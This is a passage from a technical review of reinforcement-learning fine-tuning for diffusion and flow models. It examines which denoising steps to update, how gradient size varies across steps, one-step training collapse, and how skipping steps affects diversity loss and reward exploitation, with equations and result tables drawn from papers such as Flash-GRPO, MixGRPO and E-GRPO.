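On average, the complete OP-GRPO method matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the training steps. That figure combines the effects of reusing good images, correcting for their age and truncating their paths, so it doesn't measure the benefit of truncation alone. The gain was mostly in speed. On GenEval, OP-GRPO scored 0.88 after 1,020 training steps, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO, but their best scores were 0.96 and 0.95 respectively.

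This argument against late steps is weaker in ordinary training, where $\delta$ is small because the model that made the images is only a few updates old, and clipping limits each step's ratio separately. OP-GRPO discards late steps only from reused images and still trains on late steps from the current model.

### When late steps are worth more

The best steps also depend on the reward. *Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a method that uses finished samples and doesn't need the steps of the rollout. The trainer mixes noise into a sample and measures how well the network predicts the direction back to the clean sample. Training improves this prediction for high-scoring samples and worsens it for low-scoring ones. Weightings are easy to compare because the trainer can choose any noise level.

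With $t=1$ as pure noise, most of the experiments weighted the loss by

$$w(t) \propto t^{\,2(1-\alpha)}.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ weights all noise levels equally. At $\alpha=0$, a sample at $t=0.9$ gets 81 times the weight of one at $t=0.1$, and negative values favour high noise even more. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that generates 32-by-32-pixel images on six rewards. Rewards for making the image look like a car generally worked best with a strong emphasis on high noise. A reward for matching the edges in a reference image worked best near $\alpha=0$, as did one for handwritten sevens, which were not in the original training images.

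Fine detail therefore shifted the preference towards lower noise, but not all the way to the end of the chain, because $\alpha=0$ still favours high noise. He et al. found something similar with legible text, which needs letters of the right shape and position before sharp edges can help. Their method, which gives early steps extra weight, beat Flow-GRPO by about 5.5 percentage points after some 500 training steps.

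Robot control provides a clearer example of training on late steps. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO, 2024) fine-tunes robot controllers that generate movements by denoising, and it updates only the last $K'$ steps of the chain. A controller trained on demonstrations often makes roughly the right movements already, and its remaining mistakes may be small errors in position or timing. If so, the early steps can still set the general movement while training improves the final adjustments. DPPO also uses a frozen copy of the original network for the early steps, so training the late steps can't change them. Image fine-tuning methods that use one network for the whole chain don't have this protection.

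Late steps aren't always better for robots, though. When Ma and colleagues trained simulated robots from scratch, three tasks (Acrobot, Walker and Cartpole) worked better with more emphasis on high noise than the standard method gives. A fourth, Spot, worked best with the standard weighting or slightly more emphasis on low noise. The researchers suggest that the best weighting depends on how far the model's current behaviour is from behaviour that earns a high reward. A robot that can't walk yet has to learn the whole movement, while one that walks badly may need only corrections.

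Late steps can change more when the chain is very short. *DOLLAR* (2024) makes videos in four denoising steps and updates the last two when it trains on a reward. It does this to save memory, since the reward's gradient then passes back through fewer steps of the sampler. If the four steps are equally spaced, the last two cover half of the noise range. The last two of 25 steps would cover only 8% of it and could change much less.

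DPPO and DOLLAR show that updating only the last steps can be enough for the task, but not that late steps are better than early ones. To show that, a developer would also have to train the same model on an equal number of early steps.

### Choosing steps automatically

If the best steps vary from one reward to another, a trainer could measure which ones are useful. Ma and colleagues tried this by checking how consistently different samples pull the network's output in the same direction. Let $z$ be the change in output that one sample calls for at a given noise level. The score for that level is approximately

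$$c = \frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[z]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z\rVert^2\right]}.$$

The score equals 1 if every sample would produce exactly the same change and 0 if the changes cancel out. The trainer calculates it for each noise level once, before training, and gives more weight to levels with higher scores. This weighting beat the best fixed $\alpha$ on three of the six image rewards and roughly matched it on the others.

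Ma and colleagues also tried choosing the weighting by successive halving, which starts several short runs with different weightings, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. The chosen weighting usually did at least as well as the standard one, but the search missed the best weighting for Spot. The search also took as much computation as two or three full training runs, so a developer who skips steps to save money would lose that saving unless they could reuse the chosen weighting many times.

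The best weighting can also change during training. On three image rewards, gradually shifting the emphasis from high noise to low noise beat the best fixed $\alpha$. This supports the idea behind MixGRPO's moving window, and random placement doesn't confound the comparison. For the rewards that fit the model's existing abilities, gradients from different noise levels agreed only weakly or only among a few levels. Updating early steps would then do little to improve late ones, which is a reason to update both.

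Diffusion language models write text by filling in words over a series of denoising steps, and their confidence can guide which steps to update. They choose most words with a probability above 0.9, so *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) computes the loss more often at steps with lower average confidence. This confidence reflects the model's uncertainty about the next words, whereas E-GRPO's entropy comes only from the noise schedule.

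| Method | Steps | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempFlow-GRPO | All, with extra weight on early steps | Object placement, text and preference scores | Learns faster than Flow-GRPO; using only the first four or six steps lowers performance |
| MixGRPO | Four at a time, from early to middle | Preference scores on FLUX | At least matches frozen and random windows on all four measures |
| E-GRPO | First 8 of 16, with some steps merged | HPS-v2.1 on FLUX | Beats the last eight and all 16, but the comparison may be uneven |
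| OP-GRPO | All for new images; no old late steps for reused ones | Objects, text, preference scores and video text | Truncation stabilises training; its separate effect on speed is unknown |
| Timestep Weighting | Depends on the reward and stage of training | Small images and simulated robots | Car rewards favour high noise; edges favour a milder emphasis |
| DPPO | Last $K'$ | Fine-tuning robot controllers | Late steps can be enough to improve a controller |
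| DOLLAR | Last 2 of 4 | Video | Shortens the gradient path to save memory |
| Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback | Steps with low confidence | Text | Concentrates the loss on uncertain words |

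## What goes wrong when only one step per sample is updated?

One-step training can fail because the trainer compares samples that had noise at different steps, or because the size of the gradient depends heavily on which step it updates. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-GRPO*, studied both problems in video models, where a single experiment on a large model can take hundreds of GPU days. (He and Fu also led the work on TempFlow-GRPO.)

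They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan2.1, a family of open video models. Rollouts took 20 steps on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. The sampler added noise at one step, and the trainer updated only that step. The main reward was HPSv3, a newer human-preference scorer whose scores aren't comparable with those of HPS-v2.1. For each video, they averaged the scores of the best 30% of frames.

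### Unfair comparisons within a group

The average reward depends on which step the sampler adds noise at, as the *Semantic-First* test on FLUX showed for CLIP score. If each video in a group gets noise at a different step, GRPO's advantage mixes the effect of the step with the effect of the noise drawn.

Suppose four videos are generated from one prompt. Two have noise added at an early step, and their average reward is 4.6. The other two have noise added at a late step, and their average is 5.0. At either step, a good noise draw adds 0.1 to the reward and a bad one subtracts 0.1. The mean reward for the group is 4.8, and the standard deviation is 0.224.

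| Video | Noisy step | Draw | Reward | Advantage in the mixed group | Advantage against the same step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | Good | 4.7 | −0.45 | 1 |
| B | Early | Bad | 4.5 | −1.34 | −1 |
| C | Late | Good | 5.1 | 1.34 | 1 |
| D | Late | Bad | 4.9 | 0.45 | −1 |

In the mixed group, training discourages A's good draw and encourages D's bad one. If the trainer instead compares each video only with others that had noise at the same step, both good draws get a positive advantage and both bad draws get a negative one (last column).

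The errors in the mixed group mostly average out over many videos, so they cause little bias. The noise has mean zero at every step, so a fixed penalty for early noise pushes the model in random directions that cancel. Even with only A and B, training discourages A less than B, so their combined effect still favours the good draw.

The mixed group gives a weaker training signal. Half the gap between the advantages of A and B is 0.45, compared with 1 in the fair comparison, while the random part of the gradient stays about the same size. The trainer would therefore need about five times as many videos to learn equally well. That factor depends on the invented rewards, in which the choice of step accounts for 80% of the variance. He and colleagues don't report how much the average reward varies from step to step in Wan2.1, so the signal could weaken much less in practice.

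### One step for each prompt

Flash-GRPO gives all videos from the same prompt the same noisy step and chooses a different random step for each prompt. This method, which the paper calls iso-temporal grouping, makes comparisons within a group fair while the batch as a whole still covers the denoising chain.

MixGRPO and the original Flow-GRPO-Fast already did something similar, with all the images in a group sharing their noisy steps. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) also used one shared noisy step per prompt to fine-tune a 13.6-billion-parameter video model, three months before Flash-GRPO appeared.

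This makes it harder to explain why one-step training failed in the Flash-GRPO experiments. He et al. tested a "naive" version with mixed steps and, separately, Flow-GRPO-Fast with one updated step (Flow-GRPO-Fast1). They don't say whether the samples in each Flow-GRPO-Fast1 group shared a step. If they did, as in the original design, mixed steps can't have caused that run's collapse.

Flash-GRPO also leaves variation in starting noise within each group, because every video has its own. LongCat-Video uses the same starting noise for the whole group, so all differences in reward come from the one noisy step. In the toy model used earlier, if different starting noise caused as much variation as 25 noisy steps, the correlation between the reward and the updated step would fall from 1 to about 0.2. The starting noise could therefore weaken the signal more than mixed steps do, but He and colleagues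 don't report testing this.

### The size of the gradient changes from step to step

Even with fair comparisons, prompts at different steps can have very different amounts of influence on the weights. To see why, start with the log-probability of one noisy step of size $\Delta t$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \frac{x_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_\theta}{\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta,$$

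because the sampled latent differs from the mean by exactly the added noise, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$. The network affects the mean only through its predicted velocity $v_\theta$. Differentiating the SDE update gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta = -\Delta t\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)\nabla_\theta v_\theta.$$

Combining the two gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = -\lambda(t)\;\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta, \qquad \lambda(t)=\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t}{2t}\right).$$

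The factor $\lambda(t)$ measures how far a change in velocity moves the mean, relative to the amount of noise. When the noise is small, a slight shift in the mean greatly changes the probability of the sampled latent, so the gradient is large. The sampler determines this factor, which contains no information about the reward.

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the expression simplifies to

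$$\lambda(t)=\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}.$$

The table uses 20 equal steps, so $\Delta t = 0.05$, and Flow-GRPO's default of $a=0.7$. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* also uses $a=0.7$ as its reference value.

| Noise level $t$ | Standard deviation of added noise | $\lambda(t)$ | $1/\lambda(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
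| 0.9 (early) | 0.47 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 (late) | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.84 |

If the advantages and the network's sensitivity were the same everywhere, a prompt at $t=0.1$ would produce a gradient nine times as large as one at $t=0.9$. Over the 18 steps from $t=0.95$ to $t=0.10$, the last three would account for 57% of the total squared gradient and the first nine for 10%.

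The imbalance is often worse in video models. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* points out that these models usually shift the schedule to take many small steps at high noise, and that a smaller $\Delta t$ shrinks the gradient further. A common shift formula, $t' = 5t/(1+4t)$, raises the ratio between the largest and smallest $\lambda$ over those 18 steps from 13 to about 47.

The imbalance affects full training too, but there every sample includes the same steps, so the imbalance is the same in every update. With one step per sample, the size of the gradient also depends on which steps the trainer draws. A batch with several late steps can produce a much larger gradient than one with mostly early steps. AdamW can't correct the imbalance within a batch, because it rescales the gradient only after the trainer has added together the gradients from all the prompts.

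Flash-GRPO divides each prompt's loss by $\lambda(t)$, which it calls temporal gradient rectification. LongCat-Video uses nearly the same correction, multiplying the loss by $\sqrt{t/(\Delta t(1-t))}$. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and steps of equal length, both corrections give the same relative weights as TempFlow-GRPO, which multiplies the loss by the amount of added noise. With unequal steps, TempFlow-GRPO gives longer steps more weight, while the other two give them less.

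### Late steps dominate, despite the paper's wording

He and colleagues write that early timesteps dominate the updates, but the table shows the opposite. The time convention in their equations doesn't explain the difference. Their pseudocode counts down from $T$ to 0 as it denoises, and their SDE matches the usual one with pure noise at $t=1$, so late steps have low values of $t$.

The paper's noise schedule is less certain, because it gives no formula for $\sigma_t$. But an ordinary schedule is very unlikely to reverse the result. For $\Delta t=0.05$ and $t=0.1$, the two terms in $\lambda$ add up to at least 0.95 for any value of $\sigma_t$. The gradient at $t=0.9$ would be that large only if $\sigma_t$ there were below about 0.24, and Flow-GRPO uses 2.1. The paper may use "early" to mean a low value of $t$.

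Late steps also dominate in other derivations. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* says that the gradient vanishes as $t$ approaches 1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived the equivalent factor for few-step models in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*. With four equal steps and their choice of added noise, the factor is 0.33, 0.71 and 1.41 for the first three steps. They keep the last step deterministic.

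Dividing by $\lambda(t)$ equalises the gradients whichever steps dominate, so the wording doesn't affect Flash-GRPO itself. But a developer who relied on it to fix the imbalance by hand might reduce the weight of early steps, which would make the imbalance worse.

### What balancing the gradients leaves unsolved

Dividing the loss by $\lambda(t)$ doesn't change the probability ratio. As with OP-GRPO's reused samples, the same change in the model still moves the ratio much further at a late step than at an early one, so late steps reach the clipping limit sooner. *$\lambda$-Controlled GRPO* (2026) finds that a single factor at each step determines how widely the ratios spread, how far they typically shift below 1, and the resulting imbalance in clipping. Wu and colleagues reduce this factor by choosing how much noise to add at each step, then balance the gradients.

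Using each batch for only one weight update also avoids the clipping problem, because the ratio is then always 1. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does this for the video model LingBot-Video. The model's training otherwise closely follows Flash-GRPO, with one shared noisy step per prompt and balanced gradients.

Balancing the gradients also doesn't stop GRPO's rescaling from magnifying tiny, unreliable differences in reward. To limit this, LongCat-Video divides each group's reward differences by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. If one group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.20 and another's 0.02, the second group's advantages are typically a tenth as large as the first group's. LongCat-Video attributes more stable training to this change but gives no final scores for the comparison.

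LongCat-Video also restricts the noisy step to roughly the first six of 16. This avoids the late steps, which have the largest gradients, but the model is never trained on those steps directly.

### The one-step collapse

Flow-GRPO-Fast1 failed when He and colleagues used it to train Wan2.1-1.3B without a KL penalty, a loss term that keeps the model close to the original. The gradients had large spikes, and the reward fell on both the training prompts and the 300 held-out prompts, dropping sharply at around 300 GPU-hours. Flash-GRPO kept improving under the same conditions.

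With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO-Fast1 didn't collapse, but it stopped improving early. The table lists the paper's HPSv3 scores for held-out prompts. Scores marked "about" are the paper's readings from its reward curves.

| Training on Wan2.1-1.3B | HPSv3 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67 | |
| One step, mixed within each group | 4.64 | Unstable |
| One shared step per prompt | 5.31 | Unstable |
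| One shared step and balanced gradients (Flash-GRPO) | 5.42 | Stable |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast1 with KL penalty | About 4.9 | No collapse |
| Flash-GRPO with KL penalty | About 5.35 | Stable |

Sharing the step accounts for 0.67 of the 0.78 difference between the naive version and Flash-GRPO. Balancing the gradients adds only 0.11, but it may matter more for stability. The paper doesn't report whether the scores come from the best checkpoint or the last one, which makes a big difference when a run is unstable. It also reports no repeated runs and no test of balancing the gradients with mixed steps.

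Another comparison, in the appendix, is hard to interpret. According to the text, it compares training with and without balanced gradients, and the unbalanced run collapsed between 300 and 400 GPU-hours. But the caption labels the unstable run Flow-GRPO-Fast1, which may differ from Flash-GRPO in other ways. If the caption is right, the plot doesn't isolate the effect of balancing the gradients.

### Do the remedies work elsewhere?

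Results from other papers support sharing the step, at least for GRPO. *VideoAWR* (2026) compared shared and independent steps on Wan2.1-1.3B with HPSv3 as the reward. Under GRPO, shared steps scored 4.2 and independent steps scored 2.3. With the paper's own training objective, independent steps scored slightly higher, at 7.1 against 6.8. *VideoAWR* attributes this to the probability ratio, which ties a GRPO update to the path the sampler followed. Its own objective has no such ratio, so it can train at a different step without the same problem. These scores may not be comparable with those in the Flash-GRPO paper.

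Wu and colleagues tested gradient balancing on a four-step version of Qwen-Image, an image model with 20 billion parameters. All their GRPO runs added noise at a single step and used a KL penalty. Balancing raised the final HPSv3 score from 13.69 to 13.90 with one sampling method and from 13.61 to 14.05 with their own. The model started at 12.17, so most of the gain came without balancing.

One-step training without balanced gradients doesn't always collapse. In the same study, Flow-GRPO without the balancing weights still raised HPSv3 from 12.17 to 13.62. It also improved all three rewards on a four-step version of Wan2.1-1.3B. The KL penalty may have helped, and a four-step chain has far fewer steps for the gradients to vary across. One-step Flow-GRPO-Fast didn't collapse either in the earlier image runs by Liu and colleagues, where it was only slightly worse than full training on PickScore.

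### Does one step beat full training?

Flash-GRPO beat the Flow-GRPO baseline at the budgets that He and colleagues tested. They call the baseline "full trajectory" training, but it follows an official video configuration that updates only the first half of the denoising steps, or ten steps in a 20-step rollout. The experiment therefore compares updating one step anywhere in the chain with updating the first ten, and doesn't show how Flash-GRPO would compare with training on all 20.

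The baseline, which updated many steps per sample, was also unstable. Its HPSv3 score peaked at about 5.1, compared with about 5.4 for Flash-GRPO, and collapsed between 200 and 400 GPU-hours. One-step training therefore can't be the only cause of instability in these experiments. The learning rate or another setting may have been unsuitable for the baseline, in which case better tuning could narrow the gap with Flash-GRPO.

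He and colleagues also compared models after 350 GPU-hours on VBench, a benchmark that scores separate aspects of video quality.

| Model | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Object class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B, official scores | 65.46 | 67.01 | 97.56 | 88.81 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast1 | 65.92 | 65.96 | 98.46 | 88.15 |
| Flow-GRPO, first half of steps | 65.79 | **68.60** | 97.28 | 87.92 |
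| Flash-GRPO | **66.43** | 68.28 | **98.70** | **90.00** |

Flash-GRPO leads on three measures and Flow-GRPO on imaging quality, but the differences are small and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. Flow-GRPO-Fast1 also beats Flow-GRPO on three of the four measures, which is surprising because the paper describes Flow-GRPO-Fast1 as collapsing. The table doesn't show whether this run had a KL penalty, which would explain why its videos were still reasonably good at 350 hours.

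The paper also claims a sixfold reduction in training compute. Updating fewer steps probably can't explain all of this, because the trainer still has to generate every video. If an updated step takes 3.5 times as long as a rollout step, as the FLUX timings suggest, a Flash-GRPO iteration with 20 rollout steps and one updated step would be about 2.3 times as fast as a baseline iteration with ten updated steps. It would be only 3.8 times as fast even if the baseline updated all 20. Most of the remaining saving would have to come from learning more per iteration, which depends on how well the baseline was set up.

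The paper gives no final scores for the 14-billion-parameter model, the size at which a saving would be most useful. The evidence for that model is a training curve that rises steadily for Flash-GRPO and more slowly for Flow-GRPO.

The abstract of *Flash-GRPO* claims to beat full training only under "low computational budgets". The experiments don't support a broader claim, because the paper reports no comparison in which both methods train until they stop improving. A stable run that updates more steps could improve more slowly at first and still finish with a higher reward. The comparison of shared and independent steps in *VideoAWR* can't rule this out either, because it doesn't include a GRPO run that updates the whole chain.

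## Does updating fewer steps reduce diversity or encourage reward exploitation?

Updating fewer steps doesn't seem to cause either problem by itself, but it doesn't prevent them. Models can lose diversity when training updates every step, and they can exploit the reward when training skips 40% of the steps. It isn't yet clear whether early or late steps are safer to update. The evidence that a KL penalty helps is much stronger than the evidence for any choice of steps.

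### How to measure the damage

A model loses diversity when its images for one prompt become more alike. The direct test is to generate many images from the same prompt with different starting noise and measure how much they differ. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) generated 24 images per prompt and averaged the LPIPS distance over all 276 pairs. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person.

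Their main measure is a version of Inception Score,

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\bigr)\right),$$

where $p(y\mid x_i)$ is a distribution over categories for image $x_i$ and $p(y)$ is the average over all images. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to a category and the images cover many categories. It therefore mixes quality with diversity. Neupane and colleagues also calculate it over images from many prompts at once, so a model that drew the same dog for every dog prompt and the same horse for every horse prompt could still score well. In place of a classifier they use CLIP embeddings, whose entries aren't categories, which makes it hard to say what a change of 0.01 means.

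Reward exploitation is visible when the trained reward rises while other scores fall. The easiest check is to score the images with a model that wasn't used in training. That model may miss the same flaws as the reward model, because many scoring models are trained on similar human preferences. It also scores one image at a time, so it can't detect when the diffusion model keeps producing the same good image.

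People can notice reduced diversity and reward exploitation if they see several images for each prompt. The 40 raters in the *iADD* study preferred iADD to DDPO, but they saw only one image per method for each of 30 prompts, so their preference is weak evidence about diversity.

### Compare models at equal reward

If a comparison stops every run after the same number of iterations, a method that learns slowly looks safe because it has changed the model less, and so has had less chance to reduce diversity or encourage reward exploitation.

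A standard result about probability distributions shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the original model's rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $V$. Any new distribution of images whose average reward is higher by $\Delta R$ must differ from the original by a KL divergence of at least

$$D_{\min} = \frac{(\Delta R)^2}{2V}.$$

The minimum divergence needed to reach a given gain grows with the square of that gain. In the DanceGRPO reruns on FLUX, updating four random steps kept 49% of the HPS-v2.1 gain from updating 14. This smaller gain needs only $0.49^2 = 24\%$ of the divergence, so the four-step model could be about four times closer to the original just because it had learned less. Real training moves the model farther than this minimum, and nobody seems to have measured the divergence in those runs, but the effect is clearly large enough to make comparisons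 between models with different gains misleading.

A fair comparison uses checkpoints that reach the same reward, which requires saving checkpoints throughout each run. The reward should be measured on test images made with the same sampler, because training rewards also depend on how many rollout steps had noise.

### Diversity can collapse when every step is updated

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty, updating all ten steps of each rollout. They tested the models on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, and scored the images for aesthetics, visible distortion (DeQA) and human preference.

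| Trained task | KL penalty | Score on trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Legible text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Legible text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
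| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval runs can be compared at equal reward because both reached 0.95. DeQA fell by 1.30 without the penalty and by 0.06 with it. On PickScore, training with the penalty kept 94% of the gain over the original score of 21.72.

The most worrying result is from the PickScore run without a penalty. All four quality scores rose, but Liu and colleagues report that the outputs converged on a single style and that different starting noise gave nearly identical images. A developer who checked only the held-out scorers would have concluded that training had gone well. The paper shows this collapse in example images but includes no measure of diversity, so other methods can't be compared with it numerically.

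### Skipping 40% of steps doesn't prevent exploitation

Xue and colleagues trained two image models with DanceGRPO, updating its usual random 60% of denoising steps, first on HPS-v2.1 alone and then on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score together.

| Model | Training rewards | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
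| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone lowered its GenEval score by almost 0.1, meaning the model more often got the number, colour or position of objects wrong. Its score on PickScore, a second preference model, rose, so PickScore did not reveal this decline. Xue and colleagues also say that models trained only on HPS-v2.1 tend to produce unnatural, "oily" images.

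The same reward improved every score for Stable Diffusion v1.4. That model started out much weaker than FLUX, and the pictures people preferred from it may usually have been more accurate too. FLUX already followed prompts fairly well, so it may have had less to gain from improving accuracy and more from improving style.

These results show that random skipping doesn't prevent reward exploitation. Whether skipping reduces exploitation a little is unknown, because there is no matching run that updates every step.

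### MixGRPO did less damage at a higher reward

*MixGRPO* provides a better comparison. It trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, once with MixGRPO, which updates four steps at a time, and once with DanceGRPO. The original model had a CLIP score of 0.388 and a Unified Reward score of 3.370. DanceGRPO lowered these to 0.349 and 3.270, while MixGRPO lowered the CLIP score only to 0.372 and left Unified Reward unchanged. MixGRPO also reached a slightly higher HPS-v2.1 score (0.373 against 0.367), so slower learning can't explain why it lowered the other two scores less.

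The number of updated steps might not explain it either. MixGRPO also adds noise at only four steps, which gives the scorer cleaner images during training, and its window never reaches the last ten steps. If the tests used the paper's usual mixture of trained and original models, the original model also handled the end of denoising and may have hidden some exploitation in both runs. The DanceGRPO reruns with only four updated steps can't separate these effects, because the paper reports their results only on the four scorers used to train them.

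Adding CLIP score as a second training reward raised it above its original level with both methods, to 0.400 with DanceGRPO and 0.415 with MixGRPO. Unified Reward, which was still held out, reached 3.377 with DanceGRPO and 3.430 with MixGRPO. MixGRPO still scored higher on both metrics, but adding the second reward raised DanceGRPO's CLIP score more than switching to MixGRPO had.

### Early, late and random steps may carry different risks

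Early steps settle the layout, so images from one prompt usually begin to differ there. If images with a large subject in the centre get a higher reward, training only on early steps could teach the model to put one there every time. Images might then share a composition but still differ in texture.

Training only on late steps should leave layouts more varied, but it also gives the model fewer ways to raise its reward by improving the image. The model can't easily add a missing object at the end of denoising, but it can still make surfaces glossier or edges sharper, which will raise the reward if the scorer overrates these qualities.

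At a given reward, updating a random subset of steps should have the same side effects as updating all of them, because the average gradient is the same, though the extra noise may make the side effects slightly worse. By the square-root rule, training on four random steps takes about 1.9 times as many weight updates as training on 14 to make the same progress. If the random part of each update is equally large in both runs, it accumulates with the square root of the number of updates, so the total random change in the weights would be about 1.4 times as large with four steps when both runs reach the same reward. This estimate is new, and nobody has tested it directly.

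The E-GRPO experiments on FLUX trained different parts of the denoising chain on HPS-v2.1 and also reported CLIP score, which was not used in training. The table lists their results beside those of the two HPS-v2.1 runs in *MixGRPO*. The last column is the loss in CLIP score divided by the gain in HPS-v2.1.

| Source | Updated steps | HPS-v2.1 gain | CLIP score loss | Loss per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
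| *E-GRPO* | First 4 of 16 | 0.059 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| *E-GRPO* | First 8 of 16 | 0.080 | 0.033 | 0.41 |
| *E-GRPO* | Last 8 of 16 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.15 |
| *E-GRPO* | All 16 | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.53 |
| *MixGRPO* | DanceGRPO | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| *MixGRPO* | Moving window of 4 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.27 |

Training only the late steps reduced prompt alignment the least per unit of reward gained. The late-step run also gained the least reward, which favours it in this comparison if alignment loss grows faster than reward, but its loss is still the smallest when divided by the square of the gain. This is some evidence against the idea that late training is especially prone to exploitation. The evidence isn't strong, because CLIP score mostly measures content and could easily miss oily skin or false sharpness.

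The runs that trained on the first four steps and on all 16 happened to reach nearly the same HPS-v2.1 score (0.370 and 0.366). The four-step run scored 0.011 lower on CLIP but 0.083 higher on ImageReward, so the two held-out metrics give opposite indications of which run exploited the reward more. The runs may also have used different numbers of images, and E-GRPO doesn't report how much images from the same prompt vary, so the table can't show whether training on early steps makes compositions less varied.

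The best steps may depend on the reward here too. *ReCAST* is based on the observation that a prompt-alignment scorer is informative once an image's layout exists, while a fine-detail scorer needs an almost clean image. When training on several rewards, it gives each one more weight at the steps where it is informative and keeps the total weight the same at every step. The paper tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two sets of four rewards. With one set, the method matched its baseline on the training rewards and beat it on every held-out scorer. This is close to a comparison at equal reward, and it suggests that changing the rewards' weights from step to step can reduce exploitation without skipping any steps.

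### Five steps against all 20

Neupane and colleagues tested diversity most directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO, using 20-step rollouts and CLIP score as the reward. One version updated all 20 steps and the other updated any five. At comparable rewards, the five-step version had a higher Inception Score.

They then compared two versions that generate images in branches. Updating any five steps gave a higher Inception Score than updating five late ones. They show the results of both comparisons only as bars in a chart, with no table of values or repeated training runs. No version updates only early steps.

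Closely matched rewards matter in this comparison because the differences in diversity are small. On prompts about animals doing human activities, a DanceGRPO run in the same study reached a CLIP score of 0.3886 and an Inception Score of 1.2750. The original model, probably on the same prompts, scored 0.3565 and 1.3067. Inception Score fell by about 0.01 for each 0.01 gained in CLIP score, so even a slight mismatch in this reward could produce a visible difference in diversity.

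LPIPS and Inception Score can also rank methods differently. In this study, BranchGRPO's Inception Score of 1.2917 was higher than DanceGRPO's, but its LPIPS was lower (0.7447 against 0.7624). A claim that one method preserves more diversity may therefore depend on the measure used.

Neupane and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, based on how much denoising shrinks a small region of starting noise. The more it shrinks the region, the more similar the images from nearby starting points. The shrinkage factor is the determinant of the Jacobian of the map from starting noise to finished latent. Its logarithm was −27,568 after training on all steps and −25,963 after training on a few, so training on a few steps led to less shrinkage. The difference was 1,605, with a standard error of 437.

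For the usual 512-pixel images, the latent has 16,384 dimensions, so the difference is about 10% per dimension. Without a value for the original model, we can't tell how much of the shrinkage came from training. The comparison is also at equal compute, not equal reward, so the model trained on fewer steps may have learned less.

The proof that sparse updates preserve more volume also wrongly assumes that the skipped steps remain identical to the original model. They change too, because all the steps share the same weights. The argument would apply to a system like DPPO, where the skipped steps are frozen.

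The complete iADD method starts by updating 5 steps, then increases this to 10, 15 and finally all 20. It also abandons unpromising images partway through denoising and branches from promising ones. Combined with GRPO, it reached a CLIP score of 0.4126 and an LPIPS of 0.7778, beating DanceGRPO on both reward and diversity. Because this result is for the whole method, it doesn't show how much the gradual schedule contributed.

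A test on furniture layouts shows exploitation more plainly. The reward was for placing a TV stand facing a bed and did not account for collisions between objects. When iADD and DDPO reached the same average reward, both had increased the share of objects that collided, from 53.9% with the original model to 59.2% with iADD and 63.4% with DDPO.

### A KL penalty needs care when steps are skipped

Liu and colleagues give the size of the KL penalty at one denoising step as

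$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lambda(t)^2}{2}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2,$$

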